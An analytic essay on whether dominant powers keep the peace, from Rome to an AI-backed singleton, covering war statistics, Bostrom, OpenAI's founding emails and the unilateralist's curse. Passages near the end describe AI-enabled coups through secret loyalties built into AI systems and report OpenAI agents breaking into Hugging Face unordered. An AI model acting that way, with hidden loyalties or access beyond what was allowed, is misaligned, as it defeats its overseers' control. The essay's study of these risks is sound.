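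| Britain, 1815 to 1914 | Only at sea | Europe's great powers, except between 1854 and 1871 | Colonial wars, a growing naval budget | The Concert of Europe, Bismarck's diplomacy | The First World War |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949 | Only in one weapon | The great powers | At least 110,000 dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Exhaustion after the Second World War | The first Soviet bomb |
| United States since 1991 | Yes | The great powers and most American allies | Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, about $8 trillion | Nuclear weapons above all | Not over, but China has narrowed the gap |
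| Charles V, 1519 to 1556 | No | Nobody for long | Wars with France and its allies | No peace to explain | He divided his lands |
| Napoleon, 1804 to 1815 | Nearly, on the continent | Nobody for long | 3.5 to 7 million dead | No peace to explain | Defeat by a coalition |
| Japan, 1937 to 1945 | No | Nobody | 20 to 30 million dead | No peace to explain | Defeat and occupation |
| An American or democratic lead in AI | Not yet | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
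| A single AI-backed authority | No | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The claim holds up best for peace within a dominant power's sphere. Rome's provinces, China's settled neighbours and America's allies rarely fought one another, and dominance was at least part of the reason. But the dominant powers kept fighting people outside their spheres. Rome fought on the Danube, China on the steppe and America in Iraq.

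The claim has a weaker record on peace among the great powers. Rome repeatedly fought Parthia, its only near-equal. Britain's century of dominance included four wars between European great powers. There have been no great-power wars since 1991, but there were none in the later Cold War either, when no single power dominated. Nobody can say whether the peace was worth it in any of these cases, because nobody can count the wars that did not happen.

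Most past supremacies ended violently. The American atomic monopoly ended without a war, but it had lasted only four years. Britain also let the United States overtake it without a war, the example power-transition theorists usually give of a peaceful handover.

### The bids that failed

People who argue for dominance usually cite Rome, Britain or the United States and leave out Charles V, Napoleon and imperial Japan. This is a selection error, because they choose cases by the result they want to explain and so omit supremacies that didn't last long enough to bring peace.

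Suppose ten rulers try for supremacy. Three succeed, and each sets up a peace that saves two million lives. Seven fail, and each causes a war that kills one million people. Someone who studies only the successes finds six million lives saved, but the ten attempts together killed a million more people than they saved. A ruler deciding whether to try needs the total for all ten, since he can't know in advance whether he will succeed.

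Nobody knows how often one power's supremacy has prevented war. The closest thing to a count is a study of eight systems of states by Wohlforth and colleagues, which found that balanced and lopsided distributions of power were about equally common. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power, had written that hegemony always leads back to balance. A companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), argued that he was wrong. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed it with three other books and concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the stronger versions of the theory were inconsistent with the evidence.

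The study of eight systems measured how often power was lopsided. This doesn't show how many attempts at hegemony failed, because one hegemony that lasts two hundred years can follow dozens of failed bids. The study also wasn't designed to show that lopsided periods were more peaceful. Qin lost control of China within fifteen years of uniting it, and a civil war followed.

Selection also affects how people remember the conquests. If the Gauls had driven Caesar out for good, his campaigns would look much like Japan's in China, as years of killing that achieved nothing. Historians use the term "Pax Mongolica" for the safer trade across Asia in the century after the Mongol conquests, which had killed millions.

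Some of the bias works against dominant powers. A war that nobody dared to start leaves no trace in the records, so a dominant power may get too little credit for preventing it.

### Counting wars among the great powers

Statistical studies avoid some of this selection by including every year in a period, whatever happened in it. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey did this for the years 1820 to 1965 in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). They used population, industry and armed forces to measure each major power's share of the group's total strength. They then calculated an index of concentration from these shares, later known as CON, which is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one of them has all the strength. They calculated it about every five years and compared it with the amount of war in the next five, measured in nation-months, so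 a war that two countries fight for a year counts as 24.

"Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965" tested two opposite predictions. If uncertainty about who would win causes wars, then concentrated power should bring peace, as Organski thought. If uncertainty makes leaders cautious, then equality should bring peace, as balance-of-power theorists think. The results supported the balance-of-power view in the nineteenth century, when more concentrated power went with more war, but in the twentieth century it went with less war.

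Neither half of this result is very firm, since there are only about fifteen readings for each century. Wayman, using the same data in *Bipolarity and War*, reports that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War. It was much higher after 1945. So the twentieth-century result depends heavily on two world wars and on a Cold War in which both leading powers had nuclear weapons.

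The index also can't distinguish one dominant state from two. If one state among five has half the total strength and the other four share the rest equally, CON is 0.38. If two states have 40 per cent each and the other three share the rest equally, CON is 0.41. The years after 1945 therefore count as highly concentrated even though two superpowers faced each other. The data contain no period with only one great power.

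Wayman also looked at the size of wars as well as their number. In about a third of the years, the two strongest powers held half or less of the total strength. Those years had 27 per cent of the major powers' wars, slightly fewer than chance would predict, but three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars. When the top two held more than half, three-quarters of the wars were small. Concentrated power may therefore limit how far wars spread without preventing them. None of Wayman's correlations explained more than half of the variation in the amount of war.

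Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that both camps were partly right, since there were fewer wars when power was either very evenly spread or very concentrated, and the most in between. Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depends on the other. If the pattern holds, a power that starts from rough equality and seeks dominance for the sake of peace must pass through the most dangerous range.

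Later work has not settled the matter. Ray and Bentley's *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (2010) reviewed almost four decades of research using the CON index and found inconsistent results and theories that were often implausible. They did not blame the index, which measures concentration adequately. But concentration is only loosely related to the claim that one unchallengeable state keeps the peace.

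### Pairs of states

Other researchers compare pairs of states instead of whole systems, which gives them thousands of observations. They usually find that unequal pairs fight less than equal ones. But *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) finds that large and powerful countries get into more conflicts whatever the ratio between them and their opponents. A country can become three times as strong as its neighbour because it grows, as advocates of dominance intend, or because the neighbour shrinks. In Hegre's results, growth raises the risk of conflict by more than the resulting inequality lowers it.

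Even the link between equality and fighting may be a side effect of how states became independent. Neighbouring states often became independent at about the same time and in similar conditions, so many of them started out about equally strong and stayed that way. They also had unsettled borders to fight over. The political scientist Douglas Gibler found that once he accounted for the conditions in which states became independent, the relationship between equality and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no relationship between equality and wars. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected how strength fades with distance, and reports that scholars still disagree about whether equality or preponderance is more likely to set off disputes.

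### Peace inside an order, war between orders

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, doubted that war was in decline. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he used a database of disputes in which states threatened or used force. The number of uses of force rose steadily after the First World War, but so did the number of countries. When he divided each year's total by the number of pairs of countries that could realistically have fought, he found essentially no long-run change.

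In *Only the dead*, Braumoeller thought the differences between periods came mostly from international orders, which he defined as sets of laws and practices that powerful states accept in exchange for security. An order may have a single leader, as the Western one did after 1945, or several, as the Concert of Europe did. He argued that orders reduce conflict among their members but can clash violently with one another, as the Western and communist orders did during the Cold War.

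In *International Order and Armed Conflict*, a short paper calling for more research, Braumoeller argued that these clashes arise partly because the principles that hold an order together can also justify attacking outsiders. Liberal and humanitarian ideas probably helped keep the peace among Western countries, he wrote, but they also produced the doctrine that outside powers may intervene to protect a population from its own government. Confucian ideas worked similarly in East Asia, where they gave Korea a respected place and classed the steppe peoples as uncivilised.

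Braumoeller was careful about cause and effect. Nobody knows, he wrote, whether NATO and the European Union made their members peaceful or whether countries that were already peaceful chose to join. Political scientists call the two possibilities constraining and screening. He also pointed out that the end of an order is not always bad for peace. The collapse of the Soviet order was followed by war in Yugoslavia, but he thought it improved the prospects for peace elsewhere. (Yugoslavia is an odd example, because it had broken with Moscow in 1948.)

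His findings suggest that peace within a group of states may not require dominance, and that dominance may not be enough for peace outside the group. They are also the least tested results described here. He wrote in the paper that he had found no published book or article linking international orders to states' decisions about war, and that the number of orders was small.

### What a few cases can show

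A few cases are enough to show that dominance does not always deter. Hideyoshi attacked a country under China's protection, and North Korea invaded the South despite America's huge lead in atomic bombs. A single case can also show that a weaker power sometimes backs down, as France did when it withdrew from Fashoda because its fleet was weaker.

A few cases can't show how likely dominance is to keep the peace. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, estimates that great-power wars occurred about once a decade over five centuries but counts only three in the twentieth century. If such wars came at random at the twentieth-century rate, a 35-year gap like the one since 1991 would occur by luck about one time in three. At the older rate of one a decade, the chance would be about one in thirty. How unusual the current gap is therefore depends on which rate is the right comparison, and the gap alone can't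 settle that.

The cases are also not independent. British officials studied Rome, and American officials studied Britain. American supremacy grew out of the wars that ended Britain's. Nuclear weapons make the period since 1945 hard to compare with earlier ones, and AI could bring another such change. Even if historians agreed that Rome's supremacy kept the peace, that would be weak evidence that a supremacy based on software a rival can steal would do the same.

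### Carr and Schumpeter on claims of peace

E. H. Carr, who had spent twenty years in the British Foreign Office, published *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in 1939 to criticise British and American writers who thought that all nations shared an interest in peace. Carr answered that nearly everyone would prefer not to fight, but some countries want to keep what they have and others want to change things. He argued that when the leaders of a satisfied country praise peace, they are also asking everyone else to accept its position. Peace thus becomes "a special vested interest of predominant Powers", he wrote, citing the Pax Romana and the Pax Britannica as examples.

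Schwarz (2015), in *E.H. Carr and the Realities of World Politics*, thinks Carr's book also sheds light on how Americans see their place in the world. *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, a paper from the London School of Economics, calls it a "counter-hegemonic text". But Carr's suspicion of satisfied powers made him too generous to Germany, a dissatisfied one. The first edition treated the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, as a model of peaceful change, and Carr cut the passage from the 1946 edition. Tojo's speech in Tokyo made Carr's point about Britain and America quite well, but a weaker country's complaint about the strong can be just as self-serving as the claims of the strong.

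The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described the same habit in *The Sociology of Imperialism* (1918), written as his own country's empire was collapsing. He defined imperialism as aggressiveness for its own sake, whatever aim a state gives at the time, and Rome was one of his main examples. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, a libertarian website, he mocked Roman policy for claiming to want peace while constantly producing war. He wrote that the Romans always found some interest under attack, either their own or an ally's, and if they had no ally they invented one. By their account, "Rome was always being attacked by evil-minded neighbors".

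Schumpeter attributed this to domestic politics. Rome's great landowners faced demands for land reform, and he thought foreign victories let them avoid it. The historian Arthur Eckstein, one of Wohlforth's co-authors, has since argued that most of Rome's neighbours were about as warlike as Rome, so some of the threats were real. The Mises Institute's *Explaining Imperialism* objects that Schumpeter's definition is too narrow to explain much of modern territorial expansion. American opponents of intervention, who also have a political aim, have quoted his lines on Rome since at least the Vietnam War.

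### The habits the claimants share

In nearly every case, the person making the claim belongs to the side that would dominate. Cerialis commanded soldiers whose pay came from the taxes he defended, and Crowe served the empire whose navy he thought harmless. Burnham wanted his own country to rule. Russell, who was British but would have accepted American leadership, is only a partial exception because Britain was on America's side.

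People who make the claim also tend to leave out wars against weaker peoples. Holslag (2020), in *A political history of the world*, estimates that Rome was at war for at least half of its existence, China for eleven of the last thirty centuries, and the United States for more than a hundred years since independence. A frontier raid counts the same as a world war in these figures, and a large empire has more borders to fight on. Even so, it is hard to call any of the three peaceful without saying for whom. Holslag argues that peace at the centre was often possible only because of wars at the edge.

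Powers nearly always describe their expansion as defence, and they are not necessarily lying. Even in hindsight, Holslag finds it hard to decide whether Rome or Carthage was the aggressor in their wars. Smaller states often ask a stronger power for help, as some Gauls asked Caesar, and then find that the helper stays. Holslag concludes, "There is no moral high ground in history." This is a fair warning about promises to be a different kind of great power, but it goes too far if it means that no aggressor is worse than any other.

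A warning that time is running out is common too, mainly among people who are seeking dominance or afraid of losing it. Japan's leaders in 1941 were watching their oil reserves run down. Russell wanted to act before Moscow had the bomb, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think the next few years will decide who leads in AI. Cerialis and Aristides gave no such deadline, because Rome's position seemed secure. A deadline makes acting look less dangerous than waiting, and leaves less time to check whether the danger of waiting is real. Sometimes the deadline is real, though, and Russell was right that the American monopoly on the bomb would soon end.

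### Claims that are self-serving and true

None of this shows that the claim is false. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) how a selfish ruler can bring order. A roaming bandit takes everything and moves on, but a bandit who settles down gains more by taking a share each year and protecting his victims from other bandits, so that they keep producing. His self-interest makes the protection reliable, but it also means the protection stops at the border, because he collects nothing beyond it.

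Several of the self-serving claims were partly true. Aristides flattered the Romans, but the Greek cities had stopped fighting one another. Cerialis was right that Gauls who threw off Roman rule would quarrel over who should lead. Ming and Qing emperors wanted homage for their own prestige, but Korea was at peace for most of five centuries. American officials who praise their country's alliances benefit from them, but South Korea and Taiwan did give up nuclear weapons programmes under American protection.

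Carr accepted part of this reply. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* describes his view that pure realism, the habit of looking for the interest behind every principle, offers nothing except a struggle for power. People who expose the interest behind one ideal still need another ideal to replace it, and someone will expose that one in turn.

A dominant country's leaders will say that its power keeps the peace whether or not it does, so their saying so is not evidence that it does. Their conduct is more informative when it requires sacrifice, because a government that only wanted an excuse for its dominance would not make that sacrifice. Britain made heavy sacrifices in its long campaign against the slave trade, which is good evidence that it sometimes used its navy for other people's benefit. The fleet it sent to China to defend the opium merchants is equally good evidence that it also used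 its navy for its own benefit.

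## The argument for a single AI-backed authority, and the fear that it licenses power grabs

Every hegemon has had rivals or neighbours it could not control. A singleton, as Bostrom (2005) described it in *What is a Singleton?*, could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who holds which land. It would have no rivals or neighbours beyond its control, so it could end war between states, which neither Rome nor the United States ever did.

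This definition covers far more than a world dictator. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. So would a moral code, if enough people followed and enforced it that everyone else found it best to join. Bostrom also imagined a machine that guaranteed security so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. All of these could solve coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from an agreement that nobody can enforce. His first example was arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. Another was the danger that one state or small group gets a decisive lead in technology and uses it to harm everyone else. He thought a singleton set up beforehand could prevent such a power grab and share the technology's benefits more fairly.

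Bostrom thought a singleton of some kind would probably form eventually, though he called this an open question. He pointed to a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. The breakup of empires complicates this trend, and is the main reason United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. International organisations have also grown over that period, but none of them can stop a great power from going to war.

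### Threats between powerful actors

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, philosophers at the research group Forethought, described another danger of having several powerful actors. They were mostly hopeful about a world in which groups with different values trade. If one group wants a pleasant life in our own galaxy and another cares about the rest of the universe, both can get nearly everything they want. But these groups can also make threats. In their example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whatever Bob does, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had never been there.

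Causing some harms may take far fewer resources than producing enough good to make up for them. Suppose people spend 99 per cent of resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the harm cancels all the good. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* states the same worry more briefly, warning that the future could end up "worse than nothing". Even if nobody ever carries out a threat, decent people could lose most of what they have to extortion.

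MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would help people trade without an outside enforcer. But the same methods could make a threat impossible to take back, and so more believable. They doubt that rival groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They admit that they have not studied threats in depth, and that few people have written about the subject publicly, partly for fear of encouraging threats.

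They do not conclude that one authority should rule. In the same essay, they call concentrated power an obstacle to a good future, because a small ruling group is less likely to include people with the right moral views. Anyone who uses their premise about threats to argue for a singleton has to answer this objection.

### From "some authority" to "us"

Put together, the case from conflict looks like this:

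1. Several independent actors will have advanced AI, and with it the means to do one another enormous harm.
2. Nobody above them can enforce their bargains, so they will arm against each other and some will make threats.
3. The danger adds up. If the chance of a catastrophic war is one in 200 each year, the chance of at least one such war within two centuries is about 63 per cent.
4. Threats could destroy much of the future's value even without a war.
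5. One authority that nobody could challenge would remove both dangers. If it governed tolerably well, nearly everyone would be better off than under endless rivalry.
6. Such an authority will probably form anyway, because whoever gets a decisive lead in AI can stop the others from catching up.
7. *Here "some authority" becomes "us".* We are more careful, or have better values, than the others who might get there first.
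8. So we should win the lead and use it to become that authority.

The first five steps support a treaty at least as well as a conquest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed several AI powers uniting by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. He also proposed that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity. The first six steps don't favour one candidate over another, and proponents of the argument have the least evidence for step 7.

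MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to doubt it even for people who trust their own side. They consider three possible outcomes if everyone had time and help to reflect on morality. Perhaps nobody would agree with anybody else. Perhaps humans, and even AIs and aliens, would mostly come to the same view because the arguments for it were better. Or perhaps people of our nation, religion or outlook would agree with one another but not with outsiders. Step 7 depends on the third outcome, which they think is the least plausible. If a good future requires agreement on many fine details, sharing a nationality or religion is far too little to produce that agreement. And if something in the world leads people to the right answer, it should lead outsiders there too.

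They were surprised how many readers of earlier drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future, because he would have time to work out what was good and no reason not to do it. This is close to Dante's claim that a ruler who owns everything has nothing left to desire. Billionaires provide a rough test. By Forethought's estimate, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would bring them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion. So people who could already buy almost anything give away about 6 per cent of that income. A few give far more, but nobody could be sure the dictator would be one of them.

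### How a singleton would differ from past hegemons

The outside rivals that endanger a hegemon also protect the people it rules. Bostrom notes that a badly governed state may fall behind its competitors, other states may invade or intervene, and its people may leave. Foreign technology gets in, and better-run countries give reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because it would have no outside rivals. Kant expected the despotism of a universal monarchy to end in anarchy, but Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop challengers at home.

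Past rulers also needed soldiers, who sometimes refused to obey. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains how AI could remove this check:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law.
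- Developers could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems which a government had bought and tested would one day act for somebody else. Those systems might pass the loyalty on to the next generation of AI that they helped to design.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons, with the equivalent of a huge expert staff that never objects or leaks.

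They describe these as dangers to prevent, and no army could replace its soldiers with machines today. But the danger does not depend only on robots, because the last of these routes needs mostly software.

Obedient machines would also solve the problem that destabilized Rome in the third century, when armies kept making their generals emperor. They would therefore make a single authority more peaceful, but also harder to resist. It is far from certain, however, that the machines would obey. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so though nobody had ordered them to. A single authority that relied on such systems could lose control to them even if it had no human rivals.

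Bostrom suspects that an artificial ruler would also lack the caution that held back the United States during its atomic monopoly. As Dialogue Review explains, people are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A machine that valued each gain as much as the last might take the bet at odds slightly better than even.

### What history still has to say about it

Until a singleton exists, an attempt to create one is a bid for supremacy like Napoleon's. The other powers can still fight, and they have more reason to, because losing would be permanent. Bostrom himself warned of this danger if a nation tried to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) argued that an AI singleton might free humanity from war, or might set off a catastrophic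 war between those who had one and those still trying to build one.

Zweibelson thinks no ruler has ever established lasting authority over the whole world because humans are not intelligent enough to govern everything. The reason may instead be that other states resist. Charles V and Napoleon lost because their neighbours feared them and united against them, and a more intelligent Napoleon would have frightened them more. Intelligence might let an AI-backed power win before a coalition formed, but that makes a fast, secret attempt more attractive and so gives everyone else a reason to act on suspicion.

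A singleton would also make promises harder to enforce. After Charles V released Francis I, Charles could enforce the Treaty of Madrid only by going to war again. Under a singleton, everyone else would permanently lack even that option. Any promise of fair treatment it made on its way to power would hold only as long as it still wanted to keep it.

A single authority would not end killing merely by ending war. The Qing destroyed the Dzungars and then recorded fewer frontier incidents. A singleton could also destroy a group that resisted it, and there would be no foreign government to take in refugees or publish the death toll. A world authority would not have the frontier wars that caused many of the harms of past dominance, but its police work could be just as violent.

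Gilpin's point about uneven growth is the lesson least likely to apply to a singleton. Past hegemons declined because other states grew faster, but a singleton could forbid the growth that threatened it. If the singleton were good, that would be a great advantage over every earlier peace.

### The OpenAI emails

Anyone near the front of AI development can adopt steps 1 to 6 and name themselves in step 7. OpenAI's founders did something like this, and their emails became public when Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company.

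*OpenAI email archives*, a collection of court exhibits posted on the forum LessWrong, begins in May 2015, when Sam Altman told Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people, among them Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant when it was unclear. In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was under extreme stress about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence that DeepMind held such a philosophy. At that time Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted many AI systems of about equal ability, rather than one dominant system, to keep any bad actor in check.

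By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars and a company that could make a profit. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive, and proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve members, or to sixteen if the board really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

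A week later Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, rejected the terms. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create one, and argued that OpenAI should therefore avoid any arrangement that would let Musk make himself a dictator. They believed that Musk did not intend this, but expected him to keep absolute control once the company got close to AGI. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

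Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Altman too. In the same email, they asked why being chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI was connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms sooner.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, to show that he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. OpenAI chose what to publish, but the passage about dictatorship is the same in the court's copy. Altman also had a stake in the 2017 dispute, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes as a power struggle that ended with him in the job Musk had wanted.

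OpenAI's founders set it up so that one company would not control the most powerful AI, but several of them later decided that OpenAI could not be trusted with it. One founder, Elon Musk, started xAI in 2023. According to AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, and all three companies were planning to go public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AP that the trial between Musk and OpenAI showed how much the future of AI depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their rivalries.

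### Pivotal acts and the unilateralist's curse

Some AI safety researchers have discussed a less ambitious step than ruling the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, uses "pivotal act" for an action that would permanently change the situation, such as using the first powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example, which he does not propose as a plan, is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar ending to the AI race, in which the leader uses its advantage to shut down every other AI programme by threat or attack.

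Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Other developers and governments who hear of the plan have good reason to fear the laboratory and race against it, and they become less willing to cooperate on safety. Inside the laboratory, people will fight over who decides what the act should be. He suggested that a laboratory with dangerous AI could instead demonstrate the danger and help governments regulate it. His opponents doubt that governments would act quickly enough. But Critch's point about fear holds even if they are right, because the plan would affect rivals long before anyone could carry it out.

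In 2016 Bostrom himself, with the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, identified another problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers could each seize control of the world's AI, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each judges separately whether to act and is right nine times in ten. The chance that at least one gets it wrong and acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers it is about 65 per cent. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could act, the chance of a mistake would fall below 1 per cent. So even sensible and well-meaning people should hesitate to act alone when others in the same position have held back.

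A veto creates the opposite problem. If seizing control were the right thing to do and any of the five could veto it, they would wrongly block it 41 per cent of the time. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, as long as the judges make their mistakes independently. Companies in the same industry probably do not, because they read the same essays and have similar interests. Each would also be judging whether it deserved power itself.

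### How knowing your side changes what looks fair

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer measured a bias of this kind in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the papers of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. Both lost money for every few minutes they took. If they failed to agree, the driver paid the motorcyclist what a real judge had awarded, and both still bore their costs. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for a good guess.

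Half of the pairs learned which side they were on before reading the papers, and half learned it afterwards.

| When the students learned their role | Pairs that settled | Average gap between the two sides' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the case | 72% | about $18,500 |
| After reading the case | 94% | about $7,000 |

Everyone read the same papers, so the students who knew their side beforehand must have read them differently. The bonus gave them a reason to guess honestly, which suggests that they believed their own version. A person who runs an AI company or works in the White House always knows which side they are on when they read about who should control AI. But a lawsuit between students for a few dollars is very different from a struggle for world power, so the experiment shows only that the bias can arise without dishonesty, not how strong it is in people who lead governments.

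In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained. The share of cases that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

### Two replies

People who take the conflict argument seriously can reply that its misuse does not refute it. The yearly risk of a great war is the same whether or not ambitious people cite it. If steps 1 to 5 are right, refusing to discuss any common authority leaves everyone in danger just to avoid an embarrassing argument. And if a singleton is likely to form in any case, the choice may be between one that people design together and one that somebody wins. This is a good reply, but it supports designing the authority early and with rivals, not step 8.

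The other reply is Altman's from 2015, that if careful people hold back, someone worse will win. Whether this justifies joining the race depends on how much worse the others are and how much danger the race itself adds. Suppose joining raises your side's chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent, and you think your side would have a 70 per cent chance of using the power well and your rival a 50 per cent chance. Joining then raises the chance that the winner uses the power well from 54 to 60 per cent. An added 10 per cent risk of a war or a loss of control that ruins everything would cancel that gain. If you have overrated yourself relative to your rival, as the students did, and the rival's chance of using the power well is really 60 per cent, an added risk of about 5 per cent is enough to cancel the gain.

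OpenAI's history gives this reply mixed support. Its founders feared that Google would have the most powerful AI to itself, and that did not happen. The downside was that a field with one leading laboratory became a race between several. Nobody knows whether Google alone would have moved more slowly, or been more or less careful.

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to readers who decide that they should seek power because others have worse values. They argue that someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it by a hundred would still have almost none, and could do far more good by helping humanity survive and make better decisions. This argument is convincing as applied to nearly everyone, but they allow an exception for people who could enormously multiply their power, and those are the people whose ambitions matter most.

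### Testing the safeguards

Three questions can help distinguish a proposal for a common authority from a bid for power. Would the people making the proposal accept the same one from a rival? Do they share control before anyone has taken the lead? Can anyone remove the authority if it turns out badly? The table applies these questions to earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Acceptable to its backers if a rival made it? | Control shared before the lead is won? | Who could remove the authority? |
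|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No, Washington rejected Moscow's reverse order of steps | No, the United States would have kept its bombs until controls worked | Nobody, short of breaking the treaty |
| Burnham's empire, 1947 | No | No | Nobody outside the United States |
| Musk's terms for OpenAI, 2017 | No, he feared the same from DeepMind | No, he would have diluted his control later | The board, once it had grown |
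| Aschenbrenner's deal with China, 2024 | No | No, the terms come once victory is clear | American voters |
| Amodei's coalition, June 2026 | No, he most fears a Chinese lead | Partly, with countries that meet its standards | Voters in each member country |

All five proposals fail the strict test of whether their proponents would accept the same thing from a rival. The test shows how much of the case depends on step 7, though some people would call it unfair, since a democracy may have good reasons to refuse from a dictatorship the same terms it offers. Brockman and Sutskever applied the test to Musk by asking him to see his own terms as he saw Hassabis. It persuaded them to reject a deal they had nearly signed, but it did not persuade Musk. The test works best on people who have not yet committed themselves, and listing the weaknesses in their own case may help them too.

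Sharing control early is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't rely on the winner's later goodwill. Musk may have been sincere in promising to give up control quickly, but Brockman and Sutskever feared that his reasons to keep it would grow as the company succeeded. This is Powell's commitment problem inside a company. Promises can also be hard to enforce. In 2026 Musk asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman for betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether they had betrayed the mission.

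Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and developers to agree on rules now, while nobody knows who will lead. They propose that several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems, that outsiders should check those systems for hidden loyalties, and that developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Giving more bodies access to a dangerous system increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. A government can reduce that risk by giving courts and legislatures the means to inspect what the systems do without giving them copies.

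The hardest test for a singleton is whether its rulers can be removed, because Bostrom's definition requires it to be able to defeat any internal threat to its supremacy. A world republic could meet that definition and still let voters replace its leaders, if the institution itself were permanent. This would work only if the AI systems obeyed the office rather than the person holding it, since a president who lost an election but still commanded them would not have to leave.

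A formal power to remove a leader can have little effect. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, and two former members have since testified about their concerns over his honesty. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The employees had decided who was in charge. If AI systems had been doing their work, whoever controlled those systems would have decided instead.

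People can therefore remove an authority only if some power stays outside it, such as in courts, legislatures or member states with their own AI. That brings back some of the rivalry that a singleton was supposed to end. The danger would depend on whether these bodies could block the central authority without also being able to attack one another.
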